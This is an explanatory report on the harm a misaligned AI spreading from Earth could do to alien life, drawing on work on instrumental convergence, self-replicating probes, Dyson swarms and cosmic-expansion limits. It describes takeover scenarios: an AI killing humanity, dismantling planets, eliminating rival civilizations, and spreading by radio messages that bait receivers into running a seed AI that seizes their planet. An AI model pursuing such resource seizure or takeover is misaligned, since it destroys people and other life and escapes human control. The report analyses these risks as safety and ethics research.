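# Harm that a misaligned AI spreading from Earth could do to alien life

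## How far an AI from Earth could spread, and what life it might meet

In this report, a misaligned AI is one that controls its own future and whose goals differ from what its makers would want on reflection. Most writing about misalignment concerns the danger to people, but such an AI could also leave Earth. If it spread through space to gather matter and energy, it might reach worlds where other life exists. Working out what it could do to that life, and how much this adds to the case for preventing misalignment, involves AI safety, ethics and cosmology. Nobody has confirmed life beyond Earth, so the answers rest more on theory than on observation.

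### Why an AI might expand

In the usual argument, an AI need not be hostile, or built to care about space, to spread from Earth. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, refined the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation, because those means help with almost any goal. He also claimed that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, a very intelligent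 AI need not have benevolent aims.

An AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimal digits of pi could always use another star, because more matter and energy yield more computers, more computers yield more digits, and there is no last digit. Bostrom thinks that even a modest goal may not stop an AI from using more and more resources. An AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had made 32, since each check would make it slightly more certain and, if it gave up nothing by using the resources, the goal would give it no reason to stop. The argument depends heavily on that condition. Bostrom's answer is that once spacecraft can copy themselves, an AI needs to build and launch only one working craft to gain a large part of the universe.

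Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a small mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions and let an agent allocate its resources among them. The agent's total utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term stays constant whatever happens there. Suppose a course of action in the region uses only spare resources, gives back whatever it uses and yields something extra. Adding it to the agent's plan leaves the region's term unchanged and takes nothing from other regions, so the agent does at least as well as before, and better if the extra resources are useful elsewhere. An AI that is indifferent to a planet can therefore still have a reason to mine it. The proof covers an idealized agent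 that always picks the best plan open to it, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim only that the intuition holds as far as such simple models apply to reality.

People disagree about whether a real system would behave like that agent. Everything that follows is about what a misaligned AI would do to the life in its path if it did spread from Earth.

### Crossing a galaxy

In these arguments, an AI spreads by self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that lands on an asteroid or planet, sets up a power source, mines material to build copies of itself, and launches them at further stars. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a cautious design that Robert Freitas published in 1980, in which the copying machinery weighed 500 tons and took 500 years to reproduce. Even at that rate, with the number of probes doubling every 500 years, they would outnumber the Milky Way's stars,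 of which there are about 250 billion, after 38 doublings, or 19,000 years. Nearly all the rest of the time would be spent on travel. The paper cites an estimate that fairly slow starships would take 50 million to one billion years to settle the whole galactic disc, which is at most about a tenth of the galaxy's age of some ten billion years.

### Launching for other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg studied the next step, spreading from one galaxy to the rest. They had human and alien civilizations in mind, and wanted to show that the absence of visible aliens is more puzzling than people usually suppose. They ask what known physics permits, then assume that engineers will eventually match anything nature already does and automate any task. A one-gram acorn, for example, is in effect a solar-powered machine for making a factory that makes more acorns. Based on that analogy, they choose a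 replicator mass of 30 grams, and keep Freitas's 500 tons as an upper bound.

Almost all the mass of Armstrong and Sandberg's probe is for slowing down at its destination. The probe carries no fuel for the launch, because a fixed installation, such as a coilgun, which accelerates objects with magnetic coils, brings it to full speed. Slowing a 30-gram payload from 80% of light speed with a fusion rocket requires a craft of about 15 tonnes. The launch power comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, built from material mined on the planet Mercury. One square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface powers the first mining, and the mined material becomes more collectors, which power more mining. Assuming it takes five years to turn rock into working collectors, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that this loop would take Mercury apart in 31 years, with most of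 the mass leaving in the last four.

After that, the launches take little time on a cosmic timescale. Two fusion probes for each of 762 million bright galaxies have a combined kinetic energy of 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. If the swarm turns a third of the Sun's light into useful power and the launcher wastes half of that, launching them all takes six hours. With the 500-ton replicator, it takes 11,400 years.

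Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of their design. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes that must set out for one to arrive is R = exp(dAρ), where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. Their figures give about 31 probes per galaxy at that speed. Ten times as much dust would multiply the exponent by ten and raise the number to roughly 7 × 10¹⁴, and they accept that travel beyond our small group of galaxies would then become problematic. At 80% of light speed, the same formula gives fewer than two probes per galaxy on the current dust estimate. Ten times the dust would raise that to about a thousand at most, and the six hours would grow to around four months. Expansion at a good fraction of light speed is therefore a safer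 assumption than expansion close to the limit.

On arrival, each replicator would repeat what its makers did at the Sun by finding a star with planets, dismantling one of the planets, and sending probes to the galaxy's other stars almost simultaneously. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that two or three generations of replicators could colonize nearly every star in the galaxy. This matters more for alien life than the launch energy does, because such an expansion would skip very few planetary systems and would use planets as raw material.

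### The limit that cosmic expansion sets

Gravity holds the Milky Way together with some 54 other galaxies in what astronomers call the Local Group. Beyond it, space is stretching, and the stretching is accelerating. Cosmologists allow for this by stating distances as they stand today and dividing out the later growth. On that measure a light ray leaving now covers one light-year in its first year, but once space has doubled in scale, a year of flight covers only half a light-year. The total distance it can ever cover is

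r = ∫ c dt / a(t), taken from now into the infinite future,

where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the scale of space relative to today. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, notes that lengths will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they did so from today, the sum would come to 12/ln 2, or 17.3 billion light-years, however long the journey lasted. Space is currently growing somewhat faster than that, and Ord's full calculation gives 16.5 billion. The physicist S. Jay Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, uses slightly different cosmological values and gets 16.7 billion.

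The region within that distance is the reachable universe, which Ord calls the affectable universe. It contains everywhere that something leaving Earth now could ever get to. Its radius is 16.5 billion light-years, compared with 46.4 billion for the observable universe, so it has about 4.5% of the volume ((16.5/46.4)³). Ord estimates that it contains about 20 billion of the observable universe's roughly 400 billion galaxies, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe* (2005), by J. Richard Gott and colleagues, gives a figure towards the lower end of that range, about 2 × 10²¹ stars that our radio signals will ever pass.

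A probe slower than light can't cover the full 16.5 billion light-years that light can, and its range depends on how it travels. As space expands, a coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, and those launched at 80% of light speed get only 7.6 billion light-years out, which limits them to about a tenth of the volume light could reach. Ord points out that a craft can avoid most of this loss of speed by breaking the journey into many shorter trips, refuelling and accelerating again at each stop. If it keeps up a constant fraction of light speed, it covers that same fraction of the distance light would cover, which at 80% is 0.8 × 16.5, or 13.2 billion light-years. Volume grows with the cube of distance, and 0.8³ is 0.512, so the AI would still reach about half of the volume open to light, or around ten billion galaxies.

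| Speed, as a share of light speed | Farthest distance coasting (Armstrong and Sandberg) | Farthest distance with stops (Ord's rule) | Share of the reachable volume, with stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 billion light-years | 8.3 billion light-years | 12.5% |
| 80% | 7.6 billion light-years | 13.2 billion light-years | 51% |
| 99% | 13.3 billion light-years | 16.3 billion light-years | 97% |

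By comparison, a late start would put few galaxies out of reach. About three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies become unreachable every year. Ord puts the loss at 0.02% for a delay of a million years and 20% for a delay of a billion. Even at light speed, an AI would take 30 billion years to reach half of the available galaxies and 60 billion to reach 90%. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, so much of the life that an AI from Earth might meet does not exist yet.

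All these distances assume that dark energy, the unexplained cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant strength, which looks less secure than it did when Ord wrote. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that three years of data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a survey of millions of galaxies, suggest that dark energy is weakening. The survey team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but the cosmologist George Efstathiou says he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong. The final results of a separate project, the Dark Energy Survey, also don't quite fit the standard theory, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). Ord shows that the number of reachable galaxies stays finite as long as the expansion keeps accelerating, so a modest departure from constant strength would change little. If the acceleration stopped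 for good and space kept expanding more slowly, the limit would disappear, and an expanding AI would continue until it ran into others doing the same. If space eventually collapsed instead, the AI would run out of time first. The figure of 16.5 billion light-years is the best available estimate, but it could be wrong by a lot.

### Four kinds of life it might meet

How many inhabited worlds lie within that distance is an open question, and estimates differ enormously. The harm also depends on what lives there.

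The simplest case is a world with only single-celled life. Earth was like this for most of its history, so a probe arriving here at a random moment in the past 4.5 billion years would probably have found microbes at most. Other worlds may have complex life without technology, comparable to animals and plants. Some of those creatures might be able to suffer, and none could understand what was happening to them or do anything about it.

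Technological societies that stay in their home systems might see the probes coming and try to communicate, trade or fight, but they would be badly outmatched. Humanity now uses about 12 trillion watts by Ord's figure, and the Sun puts out some 30 trillion times as much, so an AI with a swarm around even one star would have far more energy than a society like ours. Such a society could also lose a future that might have included settling space. These societies, together with microbes and complex life without technology, make up quiet life, meaning alien life that does not spread between stars.

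An expanding civilization spreads between stars and then between galaxies, and keeps what it takes. The term also covers an AI that has replaced the civilization that built it. Olson remarks in passing that accidents with badly designed superintelligence may be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe. Such a civilization could meet an AI from Earth on equal terms or better, and its likely loss is territory. In Olson's model, the first to arrive in a galaxy holds it, because its self-copying probes fill the galaxy before a rival's probes can cross from the next one. The two domains therefore meet at a thin border. Suppose an AI left Earth just as astronomers here saw another civilization starting to expand 3 billion light-years away, and both moved at 80% of light speed. While that light was traveling to Earth, the other civilization would have covered 2.4 billion light-years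 of the distance. The two would split the remaining 600 million and meet only 300 million light-years from Earth, though the AI could go much farther in other directions.

If the AI's territory came to border another civilization's, the AI would hold space that the other civilization might otherwise have settled. This displacement can affect even civilizations that no probe from Earth could ever visit. Ord calculates that two civilizations setting out today at close to light speed could end up competing for the same galaxies even if they began 33 billion light-years apart.

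## The view that a misaligned AI endangers all life within its reach

People who hold this view think even an indifferent AI could endanger aliens, because it could have a reason to mine their planet. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that living things contain energy and atoms that the AI could put to other uses. He was writing about life from Earth, but the reasoning applies equally to life elsewhere.

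Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The book's online supplement includes *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, which contains a parable that Soares wrote in 2023. In the parable, an AI kills all the people on Earth, pulls hydrogen out of the Sun to fuse it more efficiently, and races outward at close to light speed to take other stars apart, including some orbited by young alien civilizations, which also die. The AI then fills galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training, with nobody there to watch. The parable isn't evidence, but known physics gives some idea of whether its steps could happen and how long they would take.

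### From the first probe to the loss of the planet

Asteroids are a better first source of raw material for a newly arrived probe than a living planet, because lifting anything off the planet takes a lot of energy. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* describes how to build new probes from asteroid material, which most star systems probably have. The machines could then move on to a small, airless planet. If they took it apart in 31 years, Armstrong and Sandberg's figure for Mercury, life on a planet farther out might notice nothing for most of that time.

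The 31-year figure depends on machines that copy themselves quickly. Freitas's 500-ton design takes 500 years to make a copy, so it would need about 59 doublings, or roughly 30,000 years, before the copies weighed as much as Mercury. A technological society nearby would have plenty of time to study such slow machines and perhaps destroy them. The case for an unstoppable AI therefore relies on fast replication as well as fast travel.

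The AI builds the mined material into collectors around the star, which block the living planet's light. The planet might also freeze, depending on what the AI does with the energy. Machines turn nearly all the power they use into heat, which they have to radiate away. A complete shell of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would run at roughly 630 kelvin and glow in the infrared, at wavelengths around 4.6 micrometres. A planet outside the shell could receive about as much energy as before and stay warm, but photosynthesis on Earth needs wavelengths shorter than about 0.75 micrometres. Plants would die, and the animals that depend on them would starve.

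If the AI stored the energy or sent its waste heat in other directions, the planet would have only its own internal heat. For Earth that is about 0.09 watts per square metre, compared with some 240 watts of absorbed sunlight. A surface that radiates a flux F settles at the temperature

T = (F/σ)^(1/4),

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. With F at 0.09, this gives about 36 kelvin, or −237 °C. Microbes that live deep in rock on chemical energy would probably last longest.

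An AI would therefore not save an inhabited planet merely by leaving it alone. The forum discussion *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* grew out of a question about an AI nice enough to leave Earth alone but not to stop building. Life on the surface would survive only if the AI deliberately let light through. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, puts the amount needed at less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

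The planet itself comes last. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another page of the book's supplement, lists technologies that Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might use, including boiling the oceans to cool its machinery. They also cite Freitas's term "ecophagy", which means consuming a planet's ecosystems with self-replicating technology. If the AI were to take the rock as well, energy would hardly be an obstacle. Pulling Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2.5 × 10³² joules, which a swarm that turned a third of the Sun's light into useful power would collect in 23 days. With only 1% of that power, the job would take about six years. Finally, the AI could draw hydrogen out of the star, a process called star lifting, and permanently remove the sunlight.

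Microbes would die out without suffering, as far as anyone knows. Animals, or creatures like them, might endure months or years of cold and hunger. The members of a technological society would probably understand what was killing them.

A misaligned AI might also destroy such a society sooner than its mining alone would. Alexey Turchin (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, considers an alien AI hidden near Earth and reasons that it would have to stop people from building a self-improving AI that could rival it. An AI from Earth would have the same reason to stop alien engineers before it mined their asteroids. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* describes self-replicating machines that seek out and eliminate life across a galaxy. An AI indifferent to aliens could still build something similar if it regarded future rivals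 as a threat to its goals.

### Harm beyond the inhabited worlds

Most places an AI would take apart probably have no life yet. Turchin uses the term "a-risk" for events in which humans cause the extinction of aliens or prevent them from ever appearing. On Earth, animals appeared only after some four billion years, so an AI that dismantled a planet like the early Earth would kill its microbes and prevent anything that might have evolved from them. Turchin reports an argument by the physicist Alexander Berezin that the first civilization to spread will also be the last, because it will leave no room for others to arise. The first life on Earth may similarly have prevented life from arising again. Moral philosophers disagree about whether it is bad for a species never to exist, and anyone who thinks it isn't will count only the loss of the microbes as a harm.

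Expanding civilizations would lose space, and Olson's geometry shows how much. Suppose an AI leaves Earth now. A civilization 3 billion light-years away starts to expand at the moment it first sees this, and both travel at a share v of light speed. The civilization's final volume is

V = (π/3)(1 − v)[3Cv²X²(1 + v) + 2v³X³ − C³(1 − v)²(1 + v)],

where C is half the separation, here 1.5 billion light-years, and X is the distance light can still cover from the moment the civilization starts, here 16.7 − 3, or 13.7 billion. With no AI in the way it would have filled a whole sphere, of volume (4π/3)v³X³. Dividing one by the other, the civilization keeps 37% of its potential territory if both move at half the speed of light, 14% at 80%, and less than 1% at 99%. Faster travel hurts the latecomer because the AI is already much closer by the time its light arrives. At 80% of light speed, what remains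 is roughly a cone of space pointing away from Earth. Even a civilization that set out at the same moment as the AI would lose about 42%.

A civilization with expanding neighbours on two sides would do worse. Olson considers one that, just as it sets out, sees two other domains 90 degrees apart in the sky, each 3 billion light-years away. If all three expand at more than about 76% of light speed, the newcomer runs into a neighbour before reaching its full range in every direction.

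An AI would not have to be misaligned to do this harm. Turchin points out that a wave of expansion could end other civilizations whether or not the AI behind it was friendly to humans, and that even settling Mars could kill bacteria living under its surface. People with a well-behaved AI would also displace others if they took everything they could reach, but they could decide to stop short of an inhabited system or to share a galaxy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most possible minds would not want a universe with many kinds of civilization in it, and that a resource-hungry AI without that wish would shut out every other civilization in its region.

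War is the least certain of these harms. Turchin expects a collision between two waves of probes to look like a war, and suggests weapons such as artificial supernovae, focused radiation and projectiles moving at close to light speed. Inhabited planets near the border could suffer even if neither side was aiming at them. Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger (2022), in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, expect little violence between spacefaring civilizations. They argue that by the time two such civilizations meet, both will have reached the limits of technology, neither will have an easy way to destroy a domain of many galaxies, and each will get more of what it wants by trading. They had humans with an aligned AI in mind, but their argument depends on the balance of power, so it should apply to a misaligned AI too. It doesn't apply to a society too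 weak to inflict heavy losses in a fight.

### How much warning a civilization would get

Light from Earth travels faster than the probes, so a civilization with good telescopes could see the start of the expansion before anything arrived. If the expansion of space is ignored, the warning is the time the probes need minus the time the light needs:

warning = d/v − d/c = d(1/v − 1/c),

where d is the distance from Earth, v the speed of the probes and c the speed of light. At 1,000 light-years and 80% of light speed, the probes take 1,250 years and the light takes 1,000, which leaves 250 years.

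| Speed, as a share of light speed | Warning at 1,000 light-years | Warning at 100,000 light-years (about the width of the Milky Way) | Warning at 2.5 million light-years (the Andromeda galaxy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 years | 100,000 years | 2.5 million years |
| 80% | 250 years | 25,000 years | 625,000 years |
| 90% | 111 years | 11,000 years | 278,000 years |
| 99% | 10 years | 1,000 years | 25,000 years |

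Over billions of light-years, the expansion of space makes the real gap somewhat longer than the formula gives. A more serious problem is that somebody has to notice the AI's spread. At 1,000 light-years, astronomers might see the Sun fade and its light shift into the infrared. From Andromeda, one fading star among hundreds of billions would be easy to miss, and the Milky Way as a whole would change only as the AI filled it, which would take nearly 100,000 years at 80% of light speed. That delay would shorten the 625,000 years of warning. At 99%, probes launched directly from Earth would reach Andromeda before most of the change in the Milky Way was visible there. Turchin similarly argues that a wave moving at almost the speed of light would arrive unseen, while observers could spot one moving at 90% before it reached them.

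A society 1,000 light-years away would also have little time to negotiate with the probes, even with 250 years of warning. By the time it saw the Sun fade, the probes would have covered 800 light-years and be 200 away. A message sent immediately would reach them after 111 years, and a reply would take another 111, so a single exchange would take 222 of the 250 years.

Preparing to fight might work better. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a society that could already make self-copying machines might build its own swarm of collectors within a few decades, giving it the energy of a star for its defense. A society at the level of Earth in 1900 would first have to invent those machines, and nobody knows how long that would take. The defenders also have the harder job, because they must find every probe, while the AI needs only one to survive and copy itself. Turchin's list of weapons includes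 artificial clouds of dust. Armstrong and Sandberg's formula shows how badly dust can damage a fast probe, but it applies to dust along the whole route, and defenders could add dust only to the last stretch, where the probes would already be slowing down.

Distance would therefore be the best protection. Societies in other galaxies might have tens or hundreds of thousands of years to become powerful before the probes arrived, and some would no longer be quiet by then. Microbes and animals would not benefit from any length of warning.

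### Harm carried by signals

An AI that sent radio messages instead of probes would give no warning, because the messages would travel at the speed of light. Turchin describes such an attack on Earth by an alien AI whose spacecraft were much slower than light. The message would need a beacon to attract attention, pictures to teach a language, bait such as the promise of advanced technology, a blueprint for a simple computer, and a program to run on it. The program would be a small AI that could learn quickly while keeping its sender's goals. If the receivers built the computer and ran the program, the new AI could take over their planet and use it to send the message onward. An AI from Earth could try to attack alien civilizations in the same way.

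An AI can spread by signal only if the receivers cooperate, and few societies would be at the right stage to be deceived. They would need radio telescopes and computers, but no advanced AI of their own. Turchin puts humanity's period of vulnerability in the first half of the 21st century. If such a short period is typical, a signal sent to a random inhabited planet would almost always arrive before its inhabitants could receive it or after they had learned to resist it. Signals could speed up an AI's expansion in a few places, but they could not replace probes, and they do not threaten life without technology.

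*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes telling any aliens who are listening that Earth may soon build a dangerous AI. People would send the message while they still control the transmitters. It would advise aliens not to run or build anything based on a transmission from Earth until they had somehow verified that no such AI was in charge. The post suggests using existing equipment, such as the Deep Space Network that communicates with spacecraft, and aiming at groups of Sun-like stars in Andromeda, because distant civilizations would have the most time to prepare. In the discussion below the post, the proposal's defender calculates that civilizations there would have 280,000 years if the AI first had to send a ship at 90% of light speed, in line with the table above.

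Much of the proposal is aimed at the AI on Earth. An AI deciding whether to seize control would have to allow for the chance that aliens had heard the warning. If that made its expansion slower or riskier, takeover would be a little less attractive. The message could also ask aliens to treat any AI according to how it had treated its makers, which would give even a selfish AI some reason to keep people alive. Neither effect requires aliens to be listening, but the AI must take the possibility seriously and weigh it against whatever else it expects to gain.

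Commenters raised several objections:

- **Timing.** One pointed out that a civilization as unprepared as ours would benefit for only a couple of centuries, between discovering radio and either destroying itself or growing wiser. If such societies arose at random over ten billion years, a galaxy would have to produce about 50 million of them for one, on average, to be in a given 200-year window.
- **Power and reception.** Another asked how large a receiver in Andromeda would have to be, and whether anybody had done the calculation. A supporter replied that advanced civilizations would have larger receivers, perhaps as big as a Dyson swarm. But a civilization that could build one would probably have dealt with AI already and would have little need of the warning.
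- **Decoding.** The post suggests CosmicOS, an artificial language meant for any listener who knows physics and computing. A sceptic wanted to know whether physicists who had never seen it could read it, and nobody in the discussion knew of a test.
- **Exposure.** Some feared that the message would invite an attack. The post's answer is that Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so anyone able to attack almost certainly knows about the planet.

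The timing objection most undermines the stated purpose of warning aliens. The defender replied that the upside is enormous and the broadcast is cheap, so even a tiny chance of success might make it worthwhile. That reasoning would justify many long shots, and it works here only if the broadcast is less likely to do harm than to succeed.

### Aliens who might strike first

The answer about exposure covers aliens who already know that Earth has life, but not those who would tolerate life and not an expanding AI. A warning would tell them about that threat. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, describe how well-meaning aliens might decide to attack. They distinguish selfish civilizations, which value only their own interests, from universalist ones, which value things such as lives or happiness equally wherever they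 occur. Universalists who valued civilizations would normally want ours to survive. But if they concluded that humanity was going to expand quickly and destroy other civilizations, and doubted that it would change course, they might destroy it to protect the others.

Baum and colleagues think such a strike would be most likely early in humanity's expansion, because a civilization becomes harder to destroy as it spreads. Rising greenhouse gases may already show distant observers that humanity is growing fast. The paper covers human expansion in general and does not discuss an AI that has escaped control. Such an AI would give universalist aliens a stronger reason to act, though, because they could not hope to persuade it to change its ways once it had left Earth.

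The scenario has practical difficulties. Light from the start of industry two centuries ago has traveled only about 200 light-years, and a weapon has to make the journey back, so only aliens within about 100 light-years could have seen signs of industry and struck by now. Turchin cites earlier work on interstellar war, which found that an attacker would be acting on badly outdated information and that destroying one civilization would not remove the threat from others. Baum and colleagues say the scenario's likelihood is hard to estimate. If such aliens exist nearby, the danger an AI poses to them could lead them to kill people who never built one.

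### Why a pandemic would leave aliens unharmed

A pandemic that killed every human would not harm life elsewhere. It would leave most of Earth's other species alive, and the Sun and the surrounding galaxies available to whoever came next. An expanding AI would take all of these. *Alien colonization of Earth's impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about which existential risks deserve the most effort, bases its argument on this difference. In its example, there is one technological civilization for every hundred galaxies, and each can reach its neighbours' hundred as well as its own. A neighbour can eventually settle the hundred galaxies around Earth if humanity dies in a biological disaster, but a rogue AI that took over would keep them and be unlikely to let the neighbours in.

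The post mainly considers what would be valuable by human standards, so its argument depends on aliens sharing some human values. It suggests that they might, because evolution favoured traits such as a love of fun and learning on Earth and could do so elsewhere. Someone who cares about aliens for their own sake doesn't need this assumption, because the lives the aliens would have lived have some value even if people would find them incomprehensible.

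It is less clear how much of the empty space a neighbour would use. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* describes the hypothesis that spacefaring civilizations will claim most resources whether or not humanity produces one. If so, an AI from Earth would mainly take space that others would have used. If expanding civilizations are very rare, the AI would take space that would otherwise have stayed empty, though it could still destroy life that does not expand.

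Failures of other technologies could also spread beyond Earth. The forum post groups nanotechnology with biotechnology as a disaster that would leave the region free, but Turchin thinks that self-replicating nanobots might drift between stars as dust and consume the solid matter they met. He also mentions a physics experiment that sets off vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread outward and destroy everything it reached. The contrast therefore holds best between AI and disasters that cannot leave the planet, including pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

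Soares and Bensinger expect the nearest advanced aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away, because people see no sign of alien civilizations. They picture the region at stake, humanity's share of the universe, as a sphere around Earth with a radius of about 250 million light-years. Beyond it, alien superintelligences would defend their own borders. By Ord's count, a sphere of that size would hold about 70,000 of the 20 billion galaxies in the reachable universe. An AI travelling at 80% of light speed would need some 310 million years to reach the sphere's edge. The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a similar timescale. According to the book's online supplement, the ending raises the possibility that the AI will meet aliens hundreds of millions of years from now.

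Yudkowsky and Soares present that ending as their best guess about what physics allows, to give a sense of what is at stake. They say the fate of non-human minds does not seem important to the book's core argument. The danger to people is enough to support their conclusion, so they have not had to work out how much alien life such an AI would harm.

### If no single AI takes over

The contrast with a pandemic assumes that an AI catastrophe produces something able to leave Earth and hold territory. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post questions this assumption. In the familiar scenario, one superintelligent agent kills everyone and then expands to gather resources. Other writers have described humans gradually losing influence to many AI systems, or a world of specialized AI services with no dominant agent. The commenter finds it hard to tell whether aliens would face any obstacle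 in some of these cases. The commenter accepts that a superintelligent agent would probably acquire resources, but does not think such general arguments can justify more than 90% confidence about what the world would look like afterwards. Another commenter guesses that more AIs could end human civilization than could also conquer space.

A world of many AIs would not necessarily be safer for aliens. *On Eating the Sun* argues that when several agents compete for resources and control, each gains an advantage from having more machines, so all have a strong incentive to turn the Sun into machinery quickly. The same pressure could drive them to other stars, and an AI that preferred to leave inhabited planets alone might be outcompeted by one that didn't. The competition might end when one AI wins or the strongest begin to cooperate, but the nearest inhabited systems could be destroyed before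 then.

That reply works for a world of ambitious, competing AIs, but not for a catastrophe in which the AI systems break down once people stop maintaining them, or kill everyone while carrying out narrow tasks and have no goals that would take them beyond Earth. Turchin raises the possibility that advanced AI tends to be unstable and ends its own existence. He also suggests that a single self-replicating probe with quite limited intelligence could keep spreading after its makers had disappeared, so a collapse on Earth would protect aliens only if no such probe had already left.

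## The view that the AI would leave inhabited worlds alone

An AI that did not care about aliens might still spare them if doing so took almost none of its resources and brought it some advantage. People who hold this view think the AI would have reasons to let light through its collectors to an inhabited planet. Most of these reasons were first raised in debates about whether a misaligned AI would spare humanity. Not all of them apply to aliens, who did not build the AI and may be only microbes.

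### What sparing a planet would cost

A planet of radius R catches the light that falls on a disc of area πR². At the planet's distance d, the star's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The planet's share of the star's output is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)²

Earth's radius is 6.37 million metres and its distance from the Sun is 150 billion metres, so it catches (6.37 × 10⁶ / (2 × 1.5 × 10¹¹))², or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, of the Sun's output. An AI that let only this light through would give up only that fraction. A planet of a dimmer star must orbit closer to be as warm, so it catches a larger share of its star's light, but it needs about the same number of watts.

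The collectors also have to avoid blocking the planet's starlight. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, compares two designs. Collectors with engines could steer around the line between star and planet, which would lose about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the output. Alternatively, the AI could leave a permanently empty band in the swarm, following the planet's orbit, which would lose about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the output.

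Both figures are too low because they were calculated as if the Sun were a point. A gap in collectors at Mercury's distance would need a radius of about 430,000 kilometres to leave the whole face of the Sun visible from Earth. The gap would take up 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, and a permanent band of the same width would take up 0.7%. Most of the light passing through would miss the planet, so the AI could recover it with more collectors farther out. It could also close the gap and light the planet with lamps, using perhaps a few billionths of the star's output.

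The AI's simplest policy would be to leave inhabited systems alone, giving up only the stars in those systems. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, cites a simulation in which 0.3% of the Milky Way's stars have a habitable planet that doesn't always keep the same face to its star. If every one of those planets had life, the AI would give up about 0.3% of the galaxy's stars.

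| What the AI gives up | Share of one star's output | Share of the whole galaxy's output |
|---|---|---|
| Only the light that reaches the planet | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| A gap that moves with the planet | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A permanently empty band | 0.7% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The whole system | 100% | 0.3% |

An AI that left an inhabited planet alone would give up rock as well as energy. Earth makes up about half the mass of the Sun's four rocky planets, so an AI short of rock would have a much stronger reason to use an Earth-like planet. The Sun contains several thousand times Earth's mass in elements heavier than helium, but the AI would have to extract them first.

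Sparing life could also slow an AI's expansion. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year, and that killing everyone would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Ord's count of three galaxies lost per year supports this, since a month's delay would lose a quarter of one galaxy out of 20 billion. Sparing aliens should delay the AI less, because it starts with only the Sun but would have other stars by the time it reached an inhabited system, and its probes could keep spreading from those.

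### Why a small cost still needs a reason

Soares replies that an indifferent AI can mine both a star and a biosphere. A biosphere's small size would not protect it as long as the AI could get more energy out of it than it spent on extraction.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* makes the same point with money. The sunlight that reaches Earth is about the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Even if he gave the money away at random, $77 at a time, it would run out after about two billion gifts, and he could spend it on far more than two billion things. One commenter objected that Arnault does give to charity, and another put the total at around $100 million, which is about 0.06% of his fortune and more than a million times $77.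 The example supports Yudkowsky's narrow claim that wealth alone does not produce generosity, but it also suggests that a rich agent with mixed motives may spend a lot on other people.

Christiano thinks the whole dispute depends on those motives, because when sparing a species takes so few resources, even a tiny preference for or against its survival outweighs them. He points out that humanity would happily spend more than a trillionth of its resources (he puts a trillionth at $100 a year) on many goals, including helping aliens. By the table above, an AI would need to care about inhabited planets only enough to give up 1.4 trillionths of its resources to spare them. Leaving whole systems alone would take a preference about two billion times stronger.

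Christiano doubts that anyone can be confident an AI would not care at all. But some of his reasons are specific to humans, because humans created the AI and dealt with it. The AI would need a more general reason to care about aliens, such as a concern for living things that it picked up from human writing.

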